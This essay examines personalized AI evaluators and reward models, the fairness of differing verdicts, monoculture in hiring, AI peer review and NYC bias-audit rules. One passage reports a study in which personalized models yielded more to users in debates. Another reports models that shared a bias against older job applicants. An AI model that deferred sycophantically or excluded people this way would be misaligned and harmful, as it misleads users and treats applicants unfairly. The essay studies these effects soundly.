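Pooling can't remove an error that everyone shares. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) proves that if every source has the same fixed bias, the pooled estimate settles on the wrong value while its stated uncertainty keeps shrinking. For example, if every client's engineers trust famous programmers too much, adding more clients will make the common standard look more reliable without correcting that bias.

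### How reward models share what they learn

A single number can describe how strict someone is, but a personal reward model has to predict which of two long texts that person will prefer, on any subject. No single user supplies enough comparisons to train such a model from scratch, so developers train most of it on data from all users and fit a small part to each person. Three designs have shaped much of this work.

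Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, represents each user as a point in an abstract space. One network, the encoder, reads a few of the user's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over where that point lies. A second network scores a response given the point, so the same response can score high for someone who likes detail and low for someone who likes brevity. During training, the system maximizes

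(log-probability of the user's choices) − (divergence of the user's distribution from a shared one)

The second term resembles the pull toward the common average in partial pooling, since a user's distribution should move away from the shared one only if that makes the user's choices easier to predict. For a new user, the encoder uses the available comparisons without retraining. Because the result is a distribution, the system can also estimate its uncertainty and choose the questions that would be most informative about the user.

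*PAL* (pluralistic alignment; Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) is based on an older idea in psychology, that each person has an ideal point and prefers whatever is closer to it. It models each user's ideal point as a weighted mix of a few shared prototypes. If one prototype were a cautious bank and another a fast-moving studio, a payments start-up might be 60% the first and 40% the second. For a new user, the system keeps the prototypes fixed and learns only the weights. If the user has supplied no data, it can use the average of the users it has already seen.

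LoRe, or low-rank reward modeling (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), is the method closest to a rubric. It trains a model to give every response several scores instead of one, then adds them up with different weights for each user, much as the bank, the studio and the research group weighted the code reviewer's scores. The model learns the scores during training, so they need not match any criterion a person could name. All users share the same set of scores, so a new user again needs only new weights. Unlike in the partial-pooling formula, nothing explicitly pulls those weights toward the average user's.

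In both PAL and LoRe, a user's weights can't be negative and must add up to one. In PAL's basic version, this means a user's ideal point always lies between the prototypes, so a user more extreme than all of them gets the nearest available mix. An unusual principal can therefore get a standard that fits poorly even after supplying plenty of data, which would not happen under simple partial pooling.

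Bose and colleagues compared the three designs on PRISM, a collection of ratings by real people from 75 countries. With about four comparisons from each new user, VPL (58%) and PAL (59%) were slightly less accurate than a model with no personalization (61%), while LoRe reached 71%. Four comparisons give little information about a person, so some of LoRe's lead may come from better shared scores rather than knowledge of the individual. Testing LoRe with the average weights for every new user would have shown how much.

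Results on simulated users are harder to interpret. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) lists three widely used benchmarks in this field, and all three construct their users artificially. One of them, PersonalLLM, simulates each user as a weighted combination of existing reward models. LoRe assumes that people's preferences have exactly this form, so it has an advantage on PersonalLLM that it might not have with real clients.

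A model can also look personal while applying one standard to everyone. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL sometimes learns to ignore its user variable, especially when data are sparse and the scoring network is powerful enough to do without it. They checked for this by reversing all of a user's choices to create an imaginary user with opposite tastes. A working encoder placed the two users on opposite sides of the representation space, while a failed one gave them the same representation. Partial pooling also keeps a new user close to the average, but only until more data arrive, whereas this failure persists however clearly the user disagrees.

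Kim and Kim train the encoder to give opposite users mirrored representations. They also let the user variable influence the score more the clearer the user's preferences are, as w does in the simple formula. Two other papers reach a similar compromise. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) starts every user from the same learned weights and adjusts them with one or a few training steps on that user's data, so someone with little data stays near the starting point. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) combines the shared scores of LoRe with an encoder like VPL's, and derives a new user's weights from a distribution instead of a single best guess.

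### Faithful to past verdicts or to present ones?

All these methods treat a principal's choices as evidence of what the principal wants, and assume that any errors in those choices are random. Suppose the bank's engineer marks down changes from outside contributors by two points, for no good reason, and no other client does. After four judgments of such changes, a reviewer using the weights above would mark them down by one point. After twelve it would take off 1.5 points, and after a thousand, 1.99. With more data, the reviewer reproduces the engineer's prejudice more closely. Pooling reduced the effect of the prejudice at first only because the other clients didn't share it and the reviewer had few of the engineer's judgments.

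An evaluator should therefore aim at something better than past verdicts, such as the verdict the principal would give now, after careful thought. But careful thought can change the principal's standard as well as correct the verdicts, because people often work out what they want by judging examples.

Shankar and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study of nine industry practitioners using a tool called EvalGen. The practitioners were checking an AI model that picked out well-known people, places and organizations from 100 tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria, wrote several automatic checks for each, and kept the check that best matched the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades.

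Grading changed the participants' criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift". Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing unexpected kinds of bad output. Some also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two people started by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided that only most of the items had to be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. An evaluator that learned from those two grades would have learned a standard that the participant no longer held.

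The study was small, and each participant had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so their criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because new outputs keep raising new questions, as new cases do in court. They also cite earlier research on teachers, who often revise a grading rubric as they find common mistakes in students' work.

Criteria drift reduces the weight that past judgments should get. If the bank changed its policy after the first eight of its twelve judgments, only the last four describe its present standard, and w should be 0.5 instead of 0.75. A reviewer that counted all twelve would be overconfident about a standard the bank has partly abandoned. Weighting recent judgments more heavily would help, but it would leave the reviewer with less data.

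But not every change is an improvement. The practitioners who relaxed "all" to "most" may have realized that their first rule was needlessly strict, or they may have got used to an AI model that couldn't meet it. If an evaluator follows every change automatically, the threshold can fall along with the quality of the work. It would be safer for the evaluator to point out the change and ask the principal whether to adopt it and whether to revisit earlier verdicts.

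People may also prefer an evaluator not to copy them on some criteria. Five participants distrusted their own grades on criteria where they thought an automatic check would do better, such as word count. If someone has misjudged the length of 20 texts, the evaluator should apply the word limit they set, not the one their grades imply.

### Does knowing the principal make an evaluator less independent?

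A reviewer is useful partly because it catches what its principal would miss. Suppose the bank's engineer misses 30% of serious bugs. If the AI reviewer also misses 30%, but its mistakes are unrelated to the engineer's, the two together miss only 9%. If it has learned to judge exactly as the engineer does, they still miss 30%. An operator who measured fidelity by agreement would nevertheless choose the reviewer that copies the engineer, because it would agree with the engineer about every bug, while the independent reviewer would agree about only 58% of them.

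A related worry is that an AI model that knows a lot about someone will give in to them too easily. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models by adding a randomly chosen user profile, with traits such as age, education and personality, to some prompts and not to others. An AI judge then compared the personalized response with the generic one. If the profile made no difference, the personalized response should have come out ahead about half the time.

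| Situation | Personalized response was more emotionally validating | Personalized response gave more ground to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 65.8% | 26.8% (accepted the user's framing of the problem) |
| Moral judgment, where other people had blamed the user | 63.8% | 50.9% (accepted the user's framing of the problem) |
| Debate, where the user disagreed with the model | not compared | 72.6% (was more open to the user's position) |

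When given a profile of the user, models acting as advisers became warmer but challenged the user's assumptions more often, sometimes by using the profile to suggest a different explanation of the problem. In debates, they became more open to the user's view. In the one model tested this way, demographic details alone also had such an effect, but neutral text unrelated to the user did not.

Kelley and Riedl also ran ten-round debates between two copies of one model. Giving the defender a profile of its opponent did not make it change sides significantly more often. It did change sides more often when the opponent argued from personal experience, and when the model had to protect a person's long-term goal against a conflicting immediate preference, as when someone who wants to avoid injury also wants harder workouts. The bank is in a similar position when it wants a reliable payment system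 but its engineer wants a particular change approved by Friday.

This evidence about evaluators is indirect because the users were simulated and the models were writing replies instead of grading work. A reviewer should also be open to good objections. Still, a code reviewer acts more like an adviser when it gives its first verdict and more like a debating partner when the engineer disputes it. The operator could tell the reviewer about the bank's rules without telling it anything about the engineer. The operator could also ask for new facts in an appeal, since the engineer's seniority or frustration doesn't affect whether the code works.

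### The right to an unusual standard

The argument for independence is strongest for questions of fact. Whether a change will lose customers' deposits doesn't depend on who is asking, and the bank would want to know even if its own engineer had missed the problem. But how much delay the bank should accept to avoid a small risk depends on its priorities. An evaluator that overruled the bank because most clients choose differently would be replacing those priorities with other people's.

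Partial pooling doesn't justify doing that. The formula gives the best guess about a standard that the evaluator can't observe directly, and the other clients matter only as evidence for that guess. If the bank clearly states that it will accept no change without full documentation, the reviewer has much less to guess and should follow the rule, even if no other client has one like it. Moving the rule halfway toward the average would mean either misjudging what the bank wants or deciding that the bank shouldn't have it. An operator may sometimes have good reasons to decide that, such as a legal requirement, but those reasons can't come from w.

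Unusual standards can also be valuable to others. A journal that accepts careful studies with negative results serves its field partly because most editors don't want them. An evaluator that moved every journal's standard toward the average would make such a journal harder to run.

An unusual standard and a repeated mistake look alike in past verdicts. The evaluator can find the cases where a principal differs most from the other clients and ask the principal to judge them again with the relevant facts in view. Some of the most extreme verdicts will soften the second time because random error helped make them extreme, so the operator shouldn't read every softer answer as a change of mind. If the bank stands by its verdict, the reviewer should apply the bank's standard from then on. It can still mention that most other clients would have accepted the change, which gives the bank a second opinion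 and leaves the decision to the bank.

An employer with unusual hiring criteria has a weaker claim than the bank, because the applicants it turns away bear much of the cost.

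## Is it fair for the same work to get different verdicts?

Suppose a programmer sends the same application to the bank and the game studio, which use the same AI evaluator to screen applicants. The studio invites her to an interview and the bank rejects her. She might argue that this is unfair:

1. Cases that are alike in every relevant respect should get the same verdict.
2. Her two applications are alike in every relevant respect, since they are identical.
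3. The evaluator gave them different verdicts.
4. Therefore, the evaluator treated her unfairly.

The first premise is hard to reject. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives a version of it in which people are entitled to similar decisions unless there are good reasons to treat them differently. The chapter argues that unequal treatment without a reason is unjust in itself and also makes it hard for people to plan their lives, because they can't tell what they would have to do to get a job or a loan. The third premise only describes what personal standards do, so the argument depends on the second.

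### Alike for what purpose?

The purpose of a verdict determines which respects are relevant. The bank may need someone to maintain old payment software for the next ten years, while the studio needs someone who can build a new prototype every month. The evaluator then assessed the programmer for two different jobs, and the same résumé can suit one and not the other. The second premise is false, so she has no complaint against the evaluator. She would have one if the bank had interviewed another applicant with an equivalent record, because the two were competing for the same job under the same standard.

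Now suppose two examiners test people for the same driver's license, and one cares mostly about parking while the other cares mostly about highway driving. A candidate who parks badly could fail with the first and pass with the second. Neither examiner can justify this by citing different needs, because the licensing authority decides what the test is for. Other drivers also rely on a license to mean the same thing whichever examiner gave the test. Here the second premise is true and the argument succeeds, even if the examiners sincerely disagree.

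Two teachers at different schools may reasonably stress different skills when they comment on essays, and an AI grader could follow each teacher's priorities in its own comments. But if universities compare the final grades from both schools, the grader would need a common standard for those grades.

### Differences that need a reason

A principal's purpose can justify a difference in verdicts, but some differences between principals serve no purpose. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* borrows a distinction from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman between two kinds of arbitrary decision. One kind is inconsistent, as when the outcome depends on who happens to handle the case. The other kind may be consistent but lacks a good reason. The chapter's example is a coach who always picks runners by the color of their sneakers. An AI evaluator could apply the coach's standard without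 error, and the runners would still have grounds to complain.

A justified difference should at least help the principal do what it is trying to do. The bank can explain how thoroughly tested code serves its goals, but the coach can't do the same for the sneakers. Usefulness isn't enough, though. An employer with prejudiced customers might make more money by turning away applicants of a certain race, but discrimination law forbids it.

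Private companies are often legally free to use pointless criteria. The textbook chapter argues that people still expect reasons from employers and lenders, because deciding something so important on a whim is disrespectful, and that being able to apply elsewhere does little to change this. A person choosing which posts to see in their own feed owes the writers much less explanation.

When an evaluator infers a standard from past judgments, nobody may have thought about the reasons for it. The bank's engineer, for example, has never had to defend marking down outside contributors. The evaluator can also create differences that no principal wants. Suppose two employers would reach the same verdict on an applicant, and the evaluator infers each employer's verdict correctly 65% of the time, with independent errors. It will give them different verdicts about 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 45.5% of the time.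 The applicant can't tell whether a rejection reflects the employer's needs or a bad guess about them. That is a good reason for employers to write down their standards when the verdicts can harm other people.

An evaluator that keeps learning also treats people differently depending on when they apply. In the partial-pooling example, the reviewer estimated the bank's standard to be a quarter of a point stricter after twelve judgments than after four. If it screened job applicants this way, someone who barely passed in March could fail with the same application in June, even though the bank's standard had not changed. An employer can avoid this by freezing the evaluator's standard for each round of hiring.

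### When one verdict closes every door

There is also a fairness argument against a common standard. Suppose five employers each reject half of all applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all five reject someone is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If they share one evaluator and one standard, it is 50%. For 1,000 applicants, the results would look like this:

| Number of employers that accept the applicant | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
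|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent standards | 31 | 156 | 313 | 313 | 156 | 31 |
| One shared standard | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

Applicants receive 2.5 acceptances on average in both cases. The shared standard gives all of them to half the people.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call it "systemic failure" when a person gets a bad outcome from every decision-maker. They measure it by dividing the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate that independent decisions would produce. A ratio of 1 means systemic failure is no more common than it would be by chance, and the shared standard in the example has a ratio of 0.5 / 0.03125 = 16. They accept that some people deserve to fail everywhere, such as would-be lawyers who have not passed the bar exam, so a high ratio does not prove injustice.

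Creel and Hellman object to arbitrary evaluators when they operate at scale. If a hiring manager with a strange dislike of puns rejects an applicant, the applicant loses one job, and the next manager will have different quirks. If one algorithm replaces a thousand managers, the applicant faces the same quirks at every job. This can happen even if the algorithm treats men and women, or different races, equally on average, because the people it misjudges may have nothing else in common.

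In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) give the best reply, which is that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how employers choose. Suppose each of the five employers has 100 positions to fill. With independent standards, 969 of the 1,000 applicants pass at least one screening, but only 500 get jobs. With a shared standard, 500 pass and all of them get jobs. Half the applicants end up without work either way, and the shared standard only changes which half. An employer whose first choice has gone elsewhere will also move on to the runner-up, so rejection by one employer doesn't imply rejection by the rest.

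This reply greatly weakens the 3%-versus-50% comparison for hiring, but it has less force where there is no limit on the number of good verdicts, as with licenses or posts allowed to stay online. If five platforms all make the same mistake about a writer, she loses her audience on all of them, and nobody else gains a place.

Another question is whether having a chance at a job matters to people who don't get it. Creel argues that applicants whom an algorithm screens out never had a real chance, because no human considered them. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the championship when the season began. The philosopher John Broome holds that people with equal claims to something that can't be divided should have equal chances of getting it. Hedden and Raghavan reply that job applicants have unequal claims because some are better qualified.

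That answer works better for clear cases than for close ones. If two applicants are so similar that the evaluator's errors decide between them, their claims are nearly equal. Each would win sometimes with independent evaluators, but a single evaluator that repeats its errors would favor the same one every time. Creel's preferred remedy is for employers to add some randomness to their screening, which seems easiest to defend for applicants near the threshold.

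### How a more accurate evaluator can make hiring worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared evaluator can make decisions worse overall, even if it is more accurate than the evaluators it replaces. Lockout may therefore occur without any improvement in decisions. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

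Suppose one of three candidates is outstanding. Each firm's own evaluator ranks her first 60% of the time and is otherwise equally likely to rank her second or third. A shared evaluator ranks her first 70% of the time.

- With the shared evaluator, the first firm hires her 70% of the time. The second firm hires her only if the ranking put her second, which happens 15% of the time. The total is 85%.
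- With separate evaluators, the first firm hires her 60% of the time. When it misses her, the second firm takes a fresh look and hires her 70% of the time. (It ranks her first 60% of the time, and another 10% of the time it ranks her just behind the person the first firm has hired.) The total is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 88%.

The firms would hire the outstanding candidate more often if both kept their own evaluators. Each would then have a 44% chance of getting her, compared with 42.5% if both use the shared one. But neither firm has a reason to switch back alone, because its chance would fall to 40.5%. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove, under two conditions on how the rankings err, that this problem can arise however accurate the firms' own evaluators are. A much better shared evaluator avoids it. If it ranked her first 80% of the time, each firm's chance would be 45%.

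Raghavan, who co-wrote both papers, now considers monoculture less dangerous than its critics do. He and Hedden simulated markets with 1,000 candidates in which firms used one shared noisy estimate of each candidate, a separate noisy estimate for each firm, or a shared average of all the firms' estimates. The shared average chose the best candidates, separate estimates came close behind, and the single shared estimate came last. Having more independent opinions behind each decision helped, and a shared evaluator can draw on many. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that such pooling is always practical, since somebody has to pay for all those opinions. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much overall value monoculture can cause this kind of hiring market to lose, and concludes that it seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in that market. But the paper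 measures overall welfare by the total quality of the people hired, which doesn't reflect whether the same person keeps being rejected.

### One vendor, many employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real hiring algorithms, examined a vendor, pymetrics, that gave each client a personal standard. The study used the company's records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish between at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role and random people in pymetrics's database. On average, the models recommended 58% of the applicants for a position, and employers probably rejected most of the others without further review.

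Even so, the same people tended to fail repeatedly. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If every position had rejected people independently at the average rate, the figure would have been about 3%. Of those who applied to exactly ten, 4% received no recommendation, also far more than chance would produce, although this group had only 522 people.

Personal standards did make some difference. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 of the applicants through 495 models, and every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But in a simulation where people applied to jobs related to the ones they had chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from every job they applied to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

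For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections there followed the pattern of independent decisions almost exactly. The comparison is weaker evidence against using a single vendor than it looks, because the researchers had designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, which left the companies with little to agree on. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers that don't use pymetrics would often reject the same weak ones. Bommasani and colleagues found that models from one vendor reject the same people more often than chance would predict, but without an independent measure of ability, they couldn't tell how many of those shared rejections were mistakes.

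*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) offers a partial answer for language models. The researchers gave ten models from different companies pairs of invented applicants for 76 occupations and asked which one to call back. They tested each model before and after post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. An applicant counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. If a coin toss decided each model's preference, about 1% of applicants would be excluded. The actual rate was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after it.

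Most of the increase came from agreement about qualifications. Post-training made the models' choices depend more on how well an applicant's skills, degree and past jobs matched the position, which is what employers would want. Whenever an applicant was excluded, a rival got the callback instead. But the models also shared a bias against older applicants. They excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones, although the profiles compared differed only in names and graduation dates. Across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, exclusion rates ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% before post-training and from 12.2% to 21.7% afterward. An employer probably couldn't escape the bias by switching from one of these models to another, because post-training had pushed eight of the ten further against older applicants.

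The models were modest in size and read short structured profiles instead of full résumés. All ten received the same instructions, so the study doesn't show how much the exclusion rate would fall if each employer supplied its own standard.

### Why personal standards can share errors

An evaluator has to read the work before it can apply anyone's standard. In the code-review example, the reviewer gave the change 9 out of 10 for correctness, and the studio and the research group accepted it. Suppose it had misread one function and given the change a 4. All three clients put a weight of 0.4 on correctness, so every total would fall by two points, to 4.8 for the bank, 6.1 for the studio and 4.6 for the research group. All three would reject the change. Their different weights and thresholds would not protect them, because the error came before the reviewer applied any of them. If the reviewer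 had misjudged speed instead, the error would affect the studio most and might make no noticeable difference to the others.

The pymetrics system worked in a similar way. Applicants could take the tests only once every 330 days, and each employer's model used the stored results. If someone was ill on the day and scored poorly, every employer they applied to for most of the next year would use those scores. Letting people retake the tests for a new application would have given the new employer fresh results to judge, in addition to its own standard for judging them.

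Personal thresholds do less than personal criteria to prevent lockout. Suppose five employers share one ranking of applicants but reject the bottom 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70%, respectively. The average rejection rate is still 50%, and all five reject the bottom 30%. If they ranked applicants independently and kept the same thresholds, all five would reject only 2.5% of applicants.

The way developers personalize a model may also matter. In the 2022 experiments, Bommasani and colleagues adapted shared image and text models to several tasks. When they left the shared model unchanged and trained only a simple final layer, the adapted versions failed the same people or groups more often than when they retrained the whole model. LoRe, which learns only each user's weights on a common set of scores, resembles the first approach. But using a shared model didn't always make things worse. Image models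 that the researchers trained from scratch on one small dataset had even more failures in common than the adapted ones, perhaps because they had all learned that dataset's peculiarities.

### When AI systems review the same paper

Scientific peer review depends on independent readers. An author whose paper gets one careless review can hope that the other reviewers were more careful, and a committee learns more from three reviewers if they notice different things.

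In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI reviews of 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. They converted each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the reviews of each paper were, with 1 as the maximum. Average similarity was 0.811 for human reviews and 0.882 for AI reviews. Such measures mix wording with content, but the gap widened when they compared only weaknesses and questions, so boilerplate summaries can't explain it. The AI reviewers also reused stock questions, and one included the phrase "how does the method handle" in more than a fifth of its reviews.

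The AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores. The first figure isn't unusually high. The variances Cortes and Lawrence found at NeurIPS imply a correlation of about 0.46 between two human reviewers, although that was a different conference more than a decade earlier. The correlation of 0.15 stands out because it suggests that the AI reviewers applied a common standard of quality that differed from the human one.

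Baumann and colleagues also tested how well scores predicted acceptance, using 8,015 papers that had both human reviews and reviews that a detector had labeled as AI-generated. The chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one (the AUC) was 0.822 for human scores and 0.710 for AI scores. This comparison favors the human scores in two ways. The people deciding on acceptance had read the human reviews and may have trusted them more than the AI ones. Also, only about a fifth of all reviews were AI-generated, so the typical paper probably had several human scores to average and just one AI score. The gap is therefore weak evidence that AI reviewers are worse judges of papers, but better evidence that replacing human reviewers with AI would change which papers are accepted.

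Using models from several companies may add more variety in strictness than in point of view. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 ICLR papers. Gemini was more lenient, giving accepted papers a median score of 8, compared with 6 from the other two. All three scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones. Human scores also clearly separated papers chosen for talks from those chosen for posters, but no model's scores did. Criticism of missing comparisons with other methods was more common in the models' reviews, while criticism of computing costs was more common in human reviews. A single known evaluator gives people a reason to tailor their work to its tastes instead of improving it.

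Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, looked for repeated criticisms instead of similar text. An AI model listed the separate problems each review raised and matched those that meant the same thing. Gusev measured overlap as the number of shared problems divided by the number in the shorter list. At ICLR, overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Reviews still raised about seven problems each, but a third review added only 5.46 new problems to the first two, down from 6.12.

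AI use probably explains part of the increase. For the 2026 and 2027 conferences, two reviews of the same paper overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more when a detector had flagged both as AI-written or AI-edited than when it had flagged neither. Polishing or rewriting older human reviews with AI raised the overlap by less than one point, so similar style accounts for little of this difference. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have used AI in ways the detector missed, and Gusev does not claim that AI caused the change.

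More overlap between reviews is not always bad, since two reviewers who find the same fatal error are both doing their job. But a committee will usually treat a criticism as confirmed when two reviewers make it. If both asked similar models, the second review adds much less confirmation than it seems to, and a mistaken criticism becomes harder for authors to rebut. The AAAI-26 pilot limited this risk by giving each paper only one official AI review and labeling it clearly, so that readers could count it as a single opinion.

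## Can an evaluator with many standards be audited and held to account?

A job applicant can rarely tell from one rejection whether an evaluator has treated her unfairly, so she depends on an auditor who can compare many verdicts. If all employers share a common standard, the auditor can test it once, using all of their applicants. If each employer has a personal standard, the auditor must test each one separately, with fewer verdicts to go on.

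Suppose an evaluator screens applicants for 20 employers. At each one, 100 men and 100 women apply, and the evaluator accepts 30% of the men and 24% of the women. Auditors often divide the lower selection rate by the higher one to get the impact ratio, which here is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80. US agencies have treated a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination since the 1970s, so this case is borderline. The gap could also be luck. Its standard error, the typical size of chance variation in the gap, is

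√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 100) ≈ 0.063

The gap of 0.06 is therefore about one standard error, and auditors usually want about two before they rule out chance. An audit of a single employer would detect this gap only about one time in six. To detect it four times out of five, the auditor would need about 850 men and 850 women. If the auditor pools all 20 employers, the sample has 2,000 men and 2,000 women, the standard error falls to 0.014, and the gap is more than four standard errors.

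Pooling works here because all 20 employers have the same problem. Suppose instead that 19 of them accept 30% of men and 30% of women, while the other accepts 30% of men and 10% of women.

| | Men accepted | Women accepted | Impact ratio | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gap everywhere: one employer | 30% | 24% | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| Same gap everywhere: all 20 pooled | 30% | 24% | 0.80 | 4.3 |
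| One bad standard: that employer alone | 30% | 10% | 0.33 | 3.7 |
| One bad standard: all 20 pooled | 30% | 29% | 0.97 | 0.7 |

The pooled audit gives the last employer a nearly perfect score. Pooling can also produce a gap between men and women where no employer has one. Suppose the game studio accepts half of its applicants and the bank accepts a tenth, and each accepts men and women at the same rate. If 80 men and 20 women apply to the studio, and 20 men and 80 women apply to the bank, the evaluator accepts 42% of men and 18% of women in the pooled figures.

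Auditing all 20 employers separately also has a problem: even if every standard were fair, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag at least one employer 64% of the time. The auditor would do better to measure the gap within each employer, average those gaps, and also look for employers that stand out. A cutoff of about three standard errors keeps the chance of any false alarm among the 20 employers near 5% and would still catch the bad standard in the table. It would probably miss an employer that accepted 30% of men and 15% of women, because that gap would be only about 2.6 standard errors.

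### New York City's pooled audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which lets employers use an automated tool to screen job applicants only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, lists what the auditor must calculate, mainly selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median.

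The 2023 rules allow an audit to pool records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on such an audit if it has contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of questions and answers, adds that the employers need not have been hiring for the same type of position. An auditor could therefore combine the bank's and the studio's applicants, as in the example where pooling created a false gap.

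The rules don't require the published summary to give separate figures for each employer. They also let an employer with plenty of its own data choose between an audit of its own records and a pooled one. The employer with the impact ratio of 0.33 could therefore contribute its records to the pool and publish the pooled ratio of 0.97. The summary would have to give the source of the data, but readers could not work out that employer's own ratio from it.

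The rules also don't define when two versions of a tool count as the same one. This matters little if employers only choose different thresholds, but a vendor like pymetrics trained a separate model for each client, so a pooled audit would average results from models that nobody has tested individually.

DCWP does have a reason to allow pooling, since a single employer may have too few applicants in a group to produce a stable impact ratio. In one of its worked examples, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and two of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women score above the median, which gives them an impact ratio of 0.67. One more woman above the median would have raised the ratio to 1.00, and one fewer would have lowered it to 0.33. Even the department's pooled example, which has more than 2,500 applicants, includes only 17 Native American or Alaska Native women,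 seven of whom were accepted.

Auditors may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) objects that this can exclude the people the law should protect. The objection is fair, although the summary must still give the excluded group's size and selection rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio. The paper also notes that the populations in some published audits didn't look like New York's, which suggests that the data came from elsewhere.

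If there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data. DCWP has not set requirements for test data or a level of statistical significance. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that an auditor could construct the data in several ways, with very different results.

Whether the law applies depends partly on how much weight each employer gives the tool's output. The rules cover a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score 60% of the weight and an interview 40% needs an audit, but an employer that reverses those weights does not, even though both use the same scores.

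Local Law 144 does not require an employer that publishes a bad audit result to change anything, though discrimination law still applies. Enforcement has also been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, citing poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, DCWP has committed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

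The city makes the employer, not the vendor, responsible for the audit. It doesn't require any figures on age, even though the claim that has advanced furthest in the main US lawsuit over AI hiring tools is about age discrimination.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and that every employer rejected him, sometimes within hours. The plaintiffs cite more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting product and more than 27 million job offers in 2024, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*.

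These figures imply about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application had that chance and employers decided independently, only about one in 2,600 people would get no offers from 100 applications in a row. But applicants' chances differ widely, and people who rarely get offers have to apply more often. So a long run of rejections is a reason to examine the software, but it proves little by itself.

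Mobley's main theory is disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. He doesn't have to show that anyone at Workday intended that disadvantage. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools take part in hiring decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. Lin contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, where the company that made the spreadsheet plays no part in the decision.

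Mobley then asked to notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join his age claim. Workday replied that there was no common policy to challenge. Its customers can switch the AI features on or off, and the effect of at least one feature would depend on who already worked for each customer. That feature, the Workday Assessment Connector, allegedly learns an employer's preferences and recommends fewer of the people the employer tends to disfavor. Mobley's complaint links it to the pymetrics tests. Workday's lawyers said that it only connects customers to other companies' AI, but offered no evidence at the time.

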